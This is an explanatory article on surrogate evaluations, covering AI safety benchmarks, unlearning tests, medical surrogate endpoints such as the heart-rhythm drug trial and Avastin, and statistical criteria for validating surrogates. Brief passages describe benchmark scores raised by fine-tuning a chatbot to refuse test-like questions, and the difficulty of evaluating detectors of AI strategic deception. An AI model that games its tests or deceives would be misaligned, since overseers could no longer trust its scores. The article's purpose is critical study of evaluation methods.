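# Surrogate evaluations in AI safety: when a stand-in for an infeasible reference can be trusted

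## Ideal references and the tests that replace them

A surrogate evaluation is a test that stands in for an infeasible measurement. Suppose a court orders an AI company to remove the influence of a set of pirated novels from its chatbot. The company alters the model and then has to show that the alteration worked. The proper check is to train a second model from scratch, using the same procedure and the same data minus the novels, and see whether the altered model behaves like it. But developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. So the company instead asks the altered model a few hundred questions about the novels and reports how many it fails to answer.

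Most of the expense comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is later, much cheaper training on a smaller set of examples, which developers use to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. A retrained model is one trained again from scratch by the same procedure but without the data in question. The questions about the novels form a small benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models.

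In this example the retrained model is the ideal reference, the measurement or model that would settle the safety question directly if anyone could obtain it. The score on the questions is the surrogate, a feasible measurement that people use in its place. The alteration is the intervention, the change to be judged. An intervention can also be a drug, a filter on training data or a new version of a model. The vocabulary comes from medicine. Researchers there use a surrogate endpoint when the definitive outcome, such as survival, is "rare, delayed, or costly to observe", in the words of *SurroPilot* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating such endpoints.

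The company's surrogate can mislead because a lower score is not always better, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position*. A retrained model would still get some of the questions right, because reviews and plot summaries of the novels remain in its training data. A model that refuses every question about the novels would score zero but would not resemble the retrained model. Tests can also make a successful removal look like a failure. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give the model so much new information that they teach it the removed material again.

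### Four reasons why a reference is out of reach

Cost is the obstacle to retraining in the case of the novels, as it usually is when researchers try to make a language model forget. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models and attributes the field's reliance on proxy metrics to this. A developer may also lack the original training pipeline or good records of where the data came from. When researchers can't retrain a frontier model, Yoon and colleagues ask them to use an explicit stand-in, such as a smaller model retrained without the data or the last version saved before the data was added, and to state what it fails to approximate.

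Other references are too dangerous to obtain, however much money is available. A developer may want to know whether its chatbot would enable a novice to build a biological weapon. The direct test would be to give novices the chatbot and the materials and see who succeeds, but no one can ethically run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. These developers had to rely on indirect evidence.

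Some references are harmless and affordable but take too long to obtain. Companion chatbots have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. Only years of observation could show whether years of daily use cause that loneliness, but a developer has to decide about a release now. The same report calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, evidence about their effects on society accumulates slowly, and policymakers can err either by acting early or by waiting.

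The last obstacle is the lack of any agreed ground truth. Suppose an engineer builds a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags strategic deception. To find out how often the detector is right, the engineer needs cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such cases, and that the workarounds proposed so far are useful but not sufficient on their own. A false statement is not enough to label a case deceptive, because the model may be mistaken.

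*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes criteria from constructs. A criterion is something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as trustworthiness, that people can measure only through indicators. Deception is a construct, as is much else that safety tests are meant to measure. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute study of language model benchmarks, found that roughly half of them test abstract phenomena, such as "harmlessness", that lack a clear and uncontested definition.

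How far researchers can check a surrogate depends on which of these obstacles they face. If the reference is too expensive, they can retrain a small model, compare the result with the surrogate, and then argue about whether the comparison holds for large models. If the effects take too long to appear, they can study older systems whose effects are now visible. If the outcome is dangerous, they have to use a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and that task is itself a surrogate. If there is no ground truth, they have nothing to compare the surrogate with, whatever their budget, until someone settles what counts as the thing in question. Medicine has less trouble with this last obstacle, at least when the outcome is death.

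The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the justification it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Similarly, the chatbot's poor score on questions about the novels supports the claim that it fails those questions, but the claim that the novels have left no trace needs much more support.

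### Agreement across models and the effect of a change

Even when researchers can measure both the surrogate and the reference, people often confuse two ways of comparing them. One is to check whether models that do well on the surrogate also do well on the reference. The other is to check whether a change that improves a model's surrogate score also improves its performance on the reference. Either can be true without the other.

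An invented example shows the difference. Four chatbots of increasing size score 40, 55, 70 and 85 on a safety benchmark, and in use they cause 8, 6, 4 and 2 serious incidents per million conversations. The scores and incident rates agree perfectly across the four models. The developer of the chatbot that scored 70 then fine-tunes it to refuse anything that resembles a benchmark question, which raises its score to 85. If the pattern across models held, its incidents would fall from 4 to 2. They may well stay at 4, because the developer hasn't changed how the chatbot handles real users' requests.

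Two measurements will readily agree across models when they have a common cause. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 analysis of existing safety benchmarks, gives reason to suspect that they often do. It took the scores of many models on many benchmarks and extracted the single component that explains most of the variation between models, which serves as a measure of general capability. This component largely explained the differences between models on many safety benchmarks. If general capability also reduces incidents in use, benchmark scores will track incident rates across models, but this correlation reveals very little about an intervention that doesn't change capability.

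Surrogates are also harder to trust because developers often choose interventions for raising them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat benchmark scores, safety metrics and training rewards as instances of one problem, in which a score can improve while the property it represents remains uncertain, and selecting or optimizing for the score can expose the mismatch. They add that a suspicious pattern of scores does not by itself establish which mechanism produced it.

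In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Spotify researcher Mårten Schultzberg (2026) works out what a developer would need to rely on a surrogate for judging changes. A company wants to know when it can release a change to an AI product based on offline tests alone, without an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old. Schultzberg notes that offline tests are usually validated by showing either that an automated grader agrees with human graders on single outputs or that the test ranks different models as people would. Neither bears on the decision to release a change. For a customer support chatbot, for example, the offline test scores whether replies look correct under company policy, while the outcome that matters is whether customers' problems stay solved for a week without a human stepping in. To learn whether gains on the test bring gains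 in the outcome, the company needs data on past changes for which it measured both.

The company needs results from several past changes, because a single pair of results cannot show whether the relationship is stable or a fluke. Those changes also have to resemble the one now under consideration, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the analysis. A record of small edits to a chatbot's instructions may not predict what happens when the company swaps the underlying model. Statisticians call a stable relationship of this kind trial-level surrogacy, and they have formal criteria for it. A firm that routinely runs A/B tests can assemble a record of past changes, but for most of the safety questions above, even one reliable pair of results would be hard to get.

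The same distinction matters to clinical researchers who want to use an AI model's predictions as a trial outcome. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that what makes a variable a good surrogate differs from what makes a model predict well. A model might forecast very accurately which patients will decline by relying heavily on their age. Drugs don't change a patient's age, so such a model could miss the benefit of a drug that works.

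### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

The most common surrogate in AI safety is the benchmark score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and coded what each one measures and how. They defined safety broadly, including tests for bias and privacy as well as dangerous assistance. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones showed no new patterns, so their percentages describe a large collection and are not estimates from a random sample.

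Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or solely on the share of outputs that pass or fail. A binary outcome such as death can be a valid measure, but these benchmarks count failures of very different severity the same. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they chose. Coverage is also narrow, as 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 143 (68%) use only a single prompt and reply, although people mostly use chatbots in longer conversations.

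Yu and colleagues describe the typical benchmark as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Its designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, and then reduce the model's responses to a number. Often another model assigns that number, which adds a further proxy. Nobody has established how a toxicity score relates to harm, so a fall from 0.48 to 0.23 does not show that users now meet about half as much harm. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Such grounding requires less than a comparison with outcomes, since a designer can take a list of harms from a regulation without checking whether the scores predict any of them.

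Two worked examples in the review show how much a benchmark score can differ from an outcome. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, refused 82.6% of prompts for sexual content and 84.7% of prompts about violence and extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. The reviewers multiplied each failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations, where 5.93% of requests are for sexual content and 0.79% are about violence and extremism. By that estimate, the model would comply with a request for sexual content about once in 100 queries and with one about violence or extremism about once in 800. The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and the reviewers warn that WildChat is a skewed sample of users.

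The other example takes more steps to get from a benchmark failure rate to money lost in copyright suits. It multiplies a failure rate of roughly 1 in 100 under adversarial prompting by the share of real queries that are adversarial (about 1 in 100), the share of infringements that reach a court (about 1 in 1,000), the yearly queries on a platform with a thousand daily users (about 3.65 million) and a typical damages award (about $31,600). The result is a liability on the order of $10,000 a year. Every factor after the first comes from outside the benchmark, and some are rough estimates. The share that reaches court comes from dividing federal copyright cases by takedown notices, few of which can have concerned chatbots. Awards range from about $345 to $2.9 million in most cases, so the same benchmark score could lead to an estimate anywhere from around $100 to around $1 million a year.

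## Heart-rhythm drugs and other surrogates in medicine

Cardiologists in the 1980s had better reason to trust one of their surrogates than the designers of most safety benchmarks have to trust theirs. After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Having more than ten an hour strongly predicts sudden death, according to the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health. Sudden death after a heart attack usually comes from a chaotic heart rhythm, and an extra beat might plausibly set one off, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. A portable monitor could also measure a drug's effect on the beats long before anyone could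 measure its effect on deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985. It reached the market in 1986, and a similar drug, encainide, followed in 1987. The FDA approved both based on their effect on heart rhythm, without data on whether patients lived longer. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took drugs of this kind, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010). Many researchers were so confident in the drugs that they thought it unethical to give some patients a placebo.

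There were reasons for doubt. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report with a literature review, notes that safety data from the early 1980s already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. Earlier trials of rhythm drugs hadn't settled whether suppressing extra beats prevented deaths. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, explains that only beta-blockers had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and beta-blockers do much else besides suppress extra beats. Trials of other drugs were mostly small, and most hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats. So the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which showed that a full trial was feasible, and began enrolling patients for that trial in June 1987.

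The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first took one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) while doctors adjusted the dose and checked the effect on a monitor. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to stay on that drug or switch to a placebo. This design favored the surrogate, because if suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in patients who had already responded to the drug.

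*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). There were 33 nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia on the drugs, and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine, which also did harm. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 without it.

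Doctors would have struggled to notice this harm in ordinary practice. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% on placebo. But the registry record gives the usual death rate in the year after a heart attack as 8 to 15%, so a doctor who lost one treated patient in ten would have seen nothing unusual. Milder warning signs were also missing, since fainting, nonfatal rhythm disturbances and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

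The investigators could not explain the deaths at the time. *Flecainide use before and after CAST* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that cardiologists have since accepted. The drugs block sodium channels, which carry the electrical signal through heart muscle. In muscle that is short of blood, blocking these channels makes it easier for the signal to circle back and re-excite the heart, which can start a lethal rhythm. A drug can therefore remove many extra beats while adding a few fatal rhythms, and a count of extra beats measures only the first effect. The extra beats may also have been partly a sign of heart damage rather than a cause of death, in which case removing them would have done little good even without the side effect. The trial cannot separate these two explanations.

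In the terms used earlier for chatbots, the extra beats agreed with the outcome across patients, but the drug's effect on the beats did not predict its effect on the outcome. The drug improved a surrogate that was positively linked to the outcome, yet the outcome got worse, which statisticians call a surrogate paradox.

The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. The book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to that of a war. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared national death rates from coronary disease with drug sales. Sales of this class of drug fell by 75% after the trial, but death rates declined steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no bump when sales peaked. The analysis rules out the suggested 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. It also rules out the roughly 9,400 deaths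 expected if all 200,000 users had faced the excess risk seen in the trial. Many users were therefore probably at lower risk than the trial's patients. A smaller toll could still be hidden in the national figures.

Doctors still use flecainide, mostly to treat atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied the trial's result too broadly by avoiding the drug in many kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. Evidence that a surrogate fails is specific to the drug and patients studied, just like evidence that it works.

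### Torcetrapib and Avastin

The same pattern appeared with other drugs. The Institute of Medicine describes an analysis of trials in which lidocaine, another heart-rhythm drug, cut the risk of one dangerous rhythm by a third while deaths rose by a third. Milrinone, a heart failure drug, helped patients exercise longer but increased their mortality.

Torcetrapib is a later example, in which the surrogate was HDL, or "good", cholesterol. People with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in which 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group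 had risen by 72.1% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 24.9%. But 6.2% of the group had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.0% of those taking atorvastatin alone, and the risk of death was 58% higher. The trial was planned to follow patients for four and a half years but was stopped after a median of 550 days.

The cause of the extra deaths on torcetrapib remained unknown. The drug also raised blood pressure, which could have explained them, but patients whose pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose little, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). Later evidence has weakened the case for HDL as a surrogate. *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes*, a meta-analysis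 of niacin, which also raises HDL, found no evidence of added benefit for patients already taking statins. LDL is harder to dismiss, because regulators accept it as a surrogate for several classes of drug, yet torcetrapib lowered LDL and still did harm.

A surrogate called progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, overstated the benefit of the cancer drug Avastin (bevacizumab), which restricts the growth of blood vessels that feed tumors. In the E2100 trial, median progression-free survival was 5.5 months longer for women with advanced breast cancer who took Avastin with chemotherapy than for those on chemotherapy alone, but the women who took Avastin did not live significantly longer. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but in February 2008 the agency approved this use on the condition that the manufacturer, Genentech, confirm the benefit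 in two further trials.

In those trials the gain shrank to between 0.9 and 2.9 months, depending on the chemotherapy, and survival again did not improve significantly. Pazdur (2010), the head of the FDA's cancer drug office, recommended withdrawing the approval in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*. He suggested that the original 5.5 months may have been a "random high", because the researchers had stopped E2100 after only 65% of the planned events. Patients and doctors in E2100 also knew who was receiving Avastin, which could have influenced judgments of when a tumor had grown. So the first measurement of the surrogate was probably too favorable, and even a real delay in tumor growth did not lead to a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Severe side effects affected 37% of women on Avastin, against 23% of those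 on chemotherapy alone, according to Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*. The FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in November 2011.

### Blood pressure and HIV viral load

Blood pressure is the usual example of a surrogate that works, though researchers argued about it for decades. The link between higher blood pressure and more strokes and heart disease is very well established, including in an analysis of 420,000 people cited by the Institute of Medicine. The more important evidence came from trials of drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways. An analysis of 147 randomized trials found that, with minor exceptions, all the main classes of drug prevented strokes and heart disease to a similar degree for the same fall in pressure. If only one class had prevented strokes, some other action of that drug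 might have been responsible. Because the fall in pressure is what these drugs have in common, it is the likeliest cause of the benefit.

Even so, a drug can have a good effect on blood pressure and still cause harm that blood pressure readings don't reveal. In a large trial comparing four types of blood pressure drug, investigators stopped giving patients one of them, an alpha-blocker, because those patients developed heart failure at twice the rate of patients on a diuretic.

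HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has a mixed record as a surrogate. In 2000 a group of statisticians and clinicians pooled trials of HIV drugs and found that changes in viral load explained only about half of the benefit of treatment. They concluded that short-term changes were not an adequate surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. Most of the drugs in those trials could not suppress the virus fully. Partial suppression lets the virus evolve resistance, which can ruin a patient's later options while the viral load still looks better. Newer combinations suppressed the virus to undetectable levels, and full suppression tends to last and is associated with recovery of the immune system. In 2002 the FDA advised companies to use viral load as the main measure in trials. The Institute of Medicine still considers it a poor surrogate where suppression is only partial.

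Viral load also has an advantage over extra heartbeats because the virus causes the disease. The FDA-NIH group says that a surrogate that is "the disease itself" may sometimes need less evidence from trials. For hepatitis C, regulators accept the absence of detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment as a surrogate, based largely on observational studies. The worse outcomes in those studies, such as liver failure, take years to develop.

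### Accelerated approval and its record

US regulators classify surrogates by how much evidence supports them. A validated surrogate needs a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence, usually from several randomized trials, that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. A company can then get full approval for a drug without showing the benefit directly. Regulators accept the surrogate only in a defined context, so LDL cholesterol can be a valid surrogate for statins without being one for every drug that lowers it.

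The second category is surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and it owes much to the AIDS epidemic. In October 1988 the activist group ACT-UP demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters against the slow approval of HIV drugs, and eight days later the agency announced faster reviews for life-threatening diseases. A 1992 regulation created accelerated approval for serious conditions without good treatments. It lets a company sell a drug based on a "reasonably likely" surrogate, but the company must run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail. Avastin went through this whole process.

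Other drugs have stayed on the market without confirmation that they work. *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, gives the example of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that won accelerated approval in 2016 because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and at the time of the memo no completed study had confirmed that any of the four helped patients. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced a protein in the brain, although FDA statisticians had found no association in the manufacturer's trials between changes in that protein and patients' symptoms.

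The evidence behind many accepted surrogates is also weak. The Federation's memo cites a review of 15 FDA studies that tested surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation with overall survival. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) cites an estimate that about 23% of cancer surrogates track survival closely across trials. Some of the rest may be sound, since many treatments have had too few trials to tell. But the FDA's public table of more than 200 surrogates, which companies use to plan their trials, does not include the strength of the evidence for each one.

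*The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, a study of European approvals from 2011 to 2018, gives a three-level ranking of evidence for surrogates. The lowest level is a plausible biological link, the middle level is a consistent association in observational studies, and the top level is randomized trials in which changes in the surrogate go with matching changes in the outcome. In 1986, the evidence for the extra heartbeats was at the middle level.

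### The cost of waiting for final outcomes

Demanding top-level evidence for every surrogate would also lead to more deaths, because patients die while trials run. The Institute of Medicine credits surrogates with making possible the rapid development of HIV drugs in the 1990s. Gonzalez and colleagues make a similar argument for cancer treatments delivered directly to tumors. They consider the FDA's preference for survival data a significant hurdle and argue that patients need quicker measures of whether a treatment destroys the tumor. In one small trial they discuss, a radiation treatment for liver cancer delayed progression for a median of 26 months, compared with 6.8 months for the alternative, but did not improve survival. A trial that small could easily miss a real difference in survival, but the result is also consistent with the delay having no effect on survival.

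The argument for speed is strongest when patients have a deadly disease and no good treatment, as people with AIDS did in 1988. It was much weaker for heart patients whose extra beats caused them little trouble. The direct test was also feasible for these patients, since the investigators had their answer 22 months after enrollment began. The main obstacle to running the test had been the belief that its result was already known.

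Provisional approval is hard to reverse, too. When the FDA moved to withdraw Avastin for breast cancer, about 17,000 women were taking it, and survivors who credited the drug with saving them testified at the hearing. One witness pointed out that the women it had badly harmed were not there to speak. Ralph D'Agostino, a mathematician who had served on the FDA's advisory committee when it first considered the drug, argued that if progression-free survival became a standard basis for approving cancer drugs, solid data on overall survival would become harder, perhaps impossible, to obtain.

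## Statistical conditions for a valid surrogate

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gave statisticians their first formal definition of a surrogate. Prentice was responding to colleagues who used the word for almost any endpoint that correlated well with the true one. He wanted researchers to be able to tell whether a treatment affects the true endpoint from a trial that measured only the surrogate. Other statisticians have since proposed dozens of methods for deciding when a surrogate makes this possible.

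Most of the conditions use only three variables. Z is the treatment (1 for patients who get it, 0 for those who don't), S is the surrogate and T is the true outcome.

### Prentice's criteria

By Prentice's definition, S is a surrogate for T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. His main condition for this is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome is equally likely with and without the treatment. Prentice wrote the condition for death rates that change over time. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) puts it in this simpler form for outcomes that either happen or don't. A second condition, P(T | S) ≠ P(T), requires the surrogate to give some information about the outcome.

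To see why the main condition helps, note that the overall risk in each group is an average of the risks at each surrogate value, weighted by the share of patients who have that value:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z), summed over all values s

If Prentice's condition holds, the risk at each surrogate value is the same in both groups. Each group's overall risk is the average of these risks, weighted by how often each surrogate value occurs. So if the treatment doesn't change the distribution of surrogate values, it doesn't change the overall risk either.

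The reverse does not follow, although many researchers have assumed that it does, according to *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* In an invented example, the risk of death is 30% for patients with a surrogate value of 0, 10% for those with a value of 1 and 5% for those with a value of 3. These risks are the same with or without treatment, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. Without treatment, everyone has a value of 1. The treatment moves half of the patients to 0 and the other half to 3. The average surrogate value improves from 1 to 1.5, but the death rate rises from 10% to 17.5%.

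Prentice excluded only the case in which such gains and losses cancel and leave the average risk unchanged. The problem does not arise if the surrogate has two possible values, because the overall risk then depends only on the share of patients with the better value. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions match his definition only for binary endpoints.

The main condition is also very demanding. Prentice gave the example of mammography, where researchers hoped to use diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Screening must then make no difference to the death rate among women without such a diagnosis, and also none among women with one. To meet the first requirement, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumor. To meet the second, it has to be narrow enough that finding one of these tumors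 a little earlier no longer helps, so a definition that meets one requirement may well violate the other.

To check the condition, researchers need a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) lists four criteria they use in practice: treatment significantly affects the surrogate, treatment significantly affects the outcome, the surrogate and the outcome are significantly linked, and treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The last criterion is hard to verify because researchers must show that any remaining effect is zero. A small trial will often find no significant remaining effect simply because it is small. As Freedman and colleagues point out, such a result shows only that the data are consistent with the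 condition.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. A researcher estimates the effect on the outcome twice, once in the ordinary way and once after adjusting for the surrogate, and calculates

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

If adjustment removes the whole effect, the proportion is 1. If it changes nothing, the proportion is 0.

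They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, counting only events after the first year. The drug's effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261. It shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for each man's cholesterol level at one year, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for the proportion explained ran from 0.07 to 5.91. Unlike a true proportion, this ratio can exceed 1, because the adjusted effect may have the opposite sign from the unadjusted one.

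The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated what researchers could demonstrate about a surrogate that truly explains a treatment's whole effect. If the effect is twice its standard error, they have at most a 39% chance of demonstrating that the surrogate explains at least half of it. If the effect is four times its standard error, the chance is at most 92%. Demonstrating that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters is much harder. Even with an effect eight times its standard error, which few prevention trials find, the chance is at most 73%.

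The share of an effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds, and researchers often have no good reason to prefer one scale. Measurement is another difficulty because a man's cholesterol varies from one blood test to the next. A single reading only approximates his usual level, so adjusting for it would leave some of the drug's effect unexplained even if all of the effect came through cholesterol.

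Prentice's condition and the proportion explained share a deeper problem, because both compare treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same surrogate value. In a blood pressure trial, for example, the placebo patients with normal pressure at the end are those whose pressure came down unaided. The treated patients with normal pressure include some with worse arteries, whose pressure came down only because of the drug. The investigators randomized the drug but not the final blood pressure, so the two groups may differ in their risk of stroke for reasons other than the treatment.

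### Principal stratification

Weir and Taylor's review *Informed decision‐making* (2022) describes a way around this problem that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002. Every patient has two potential surrogate values, S(1) with the treatment and S(0) without it, but only one ever occurs. Frangakis and Rubin grouped patients by the pair of values. If the surrogate is either normal or abnormal, there are four groups: patients who would be normal either way, abnormal either way, normal only with the treatment, or abnormal only with the treatment. Treatment assignment does not change a patient's group, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair.

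S is then a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate it doesn't change:

among patients with S(0) = S(1) = s, the distribution of T(1) equals the distribution of T(0), for every s

Frangakis and Rubin called this property causal necessity, because the outcome can change only if the surrogate changes. They also required the surrogate to predict the outcome well in future studies. If flecainide killed patients who would have had the same number of extra heartbeats without it, those beats were not a principal surrogate for death.

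Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, extended the idea from a yes-or-no condition to a surface. The surface gives the treatment's effect on the outcome for each pair of potential surrogate values, one with treatment and one without. For a useful surrogate, this effect is zero where the two values are equal and grows as the treatment improves the surrogate more.

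Nobody can observe both values for the same patient, so nobody can see who belongs to which group. Researchers have to fill in the missing value with assumptions, and different assumptions can give different answers. Vaccine trials are easier because people who have never been exposed to a virus usually have no antibodies to it without the vaccine. S(0) is then known for everyone, and S(1) is missing only for those on placebo.

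Causal necessity also restricts a treatment's effect on the outcome only in people whose surrogate the treatment doesn't change. A drug could therefore raise a principal surrogate in every patient and harm them all.

### Trial-level R-squared

Another approach looks for a pattern across many trials instead of explaining what happens within one. *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) moved toward this by separating two quantities that the proportion explained had combined. One is the association between surrogate and outcome among patients who get the same treatment. The other, the relative effect, is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and prevents 5 strokes per 1,000 patients, the relative effect is 0.5 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients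 for each point. To use this ratio to predict the result of the next trial, researchers have to assume that it will stay the same, and a single trial can't show whether it does.

Two years later Buyse, Molenberghs and other colleagues extended the method to several trials. For each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. Then they fit a line through the pairs:

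βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for:

trial-level R² = 1 − (variance of βᵢ around the line ÷ total variance of βᵢ)

A trial-level R-squared of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that a linear prediction from the surrogate effect is no better than ignoring it. The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between S and T among patients within a trial, after removing the treatment's average effect on each. It can be high when the trial-level R-squared is low, as the case of the extra heartbeats suggests. British guidance on new medicines, which Weir and Taylor quote, therefore treats an association among patients as insufficient by itself.

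The advantage of this method over adjustment within one trial is that each αᵢ and βᵢ comes from a randomized comparison, so differences in patients' underlying health do not bias either number. But differences between trials are not randomized. Older trials may have tested weaker drugs in sicker patients, and the line across trials may partly reflect such differences.

Estimating the trial-level relationship also requires many trials, because each trial supplies only one point. With ten trials and an observed trial-level R-squared of 0.64, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.90, even ignoring the error in each trial's own estimates. If the trials all tested similar drugs at similar doses, the points will lie close together and the slope will be hard to estimate. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe a useful check that doesn't rely on a single summary number. For each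 trial in turn, they hide the outcome result, predict it from that trial's surrogate result and all the other trials, and see whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. Their example is multiple sclerosis, with relapses and brain lesions as surrogates for worsening disability.

The original formulas suited outcomes on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, but were hard to apply to deaths or yes-or-no events. Later versions use information theory to measure how much knowing the treatment's effect on S reduces uncertainty about its effect on T. This gives a number that can be compared across all types of outcome.

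*Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 88 papers on methods for evaluating surrogates. It concluded that principal stratification and related causal methods may be the most appropriate in theory, but that methods based on many trials were ahead in practice, mainly because researchers find them easier to compute and interpret. The trial-level surrogacy that Schultzberg recommends for changes to AI products also needs data from many trials.

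### The surrogate threshold effect

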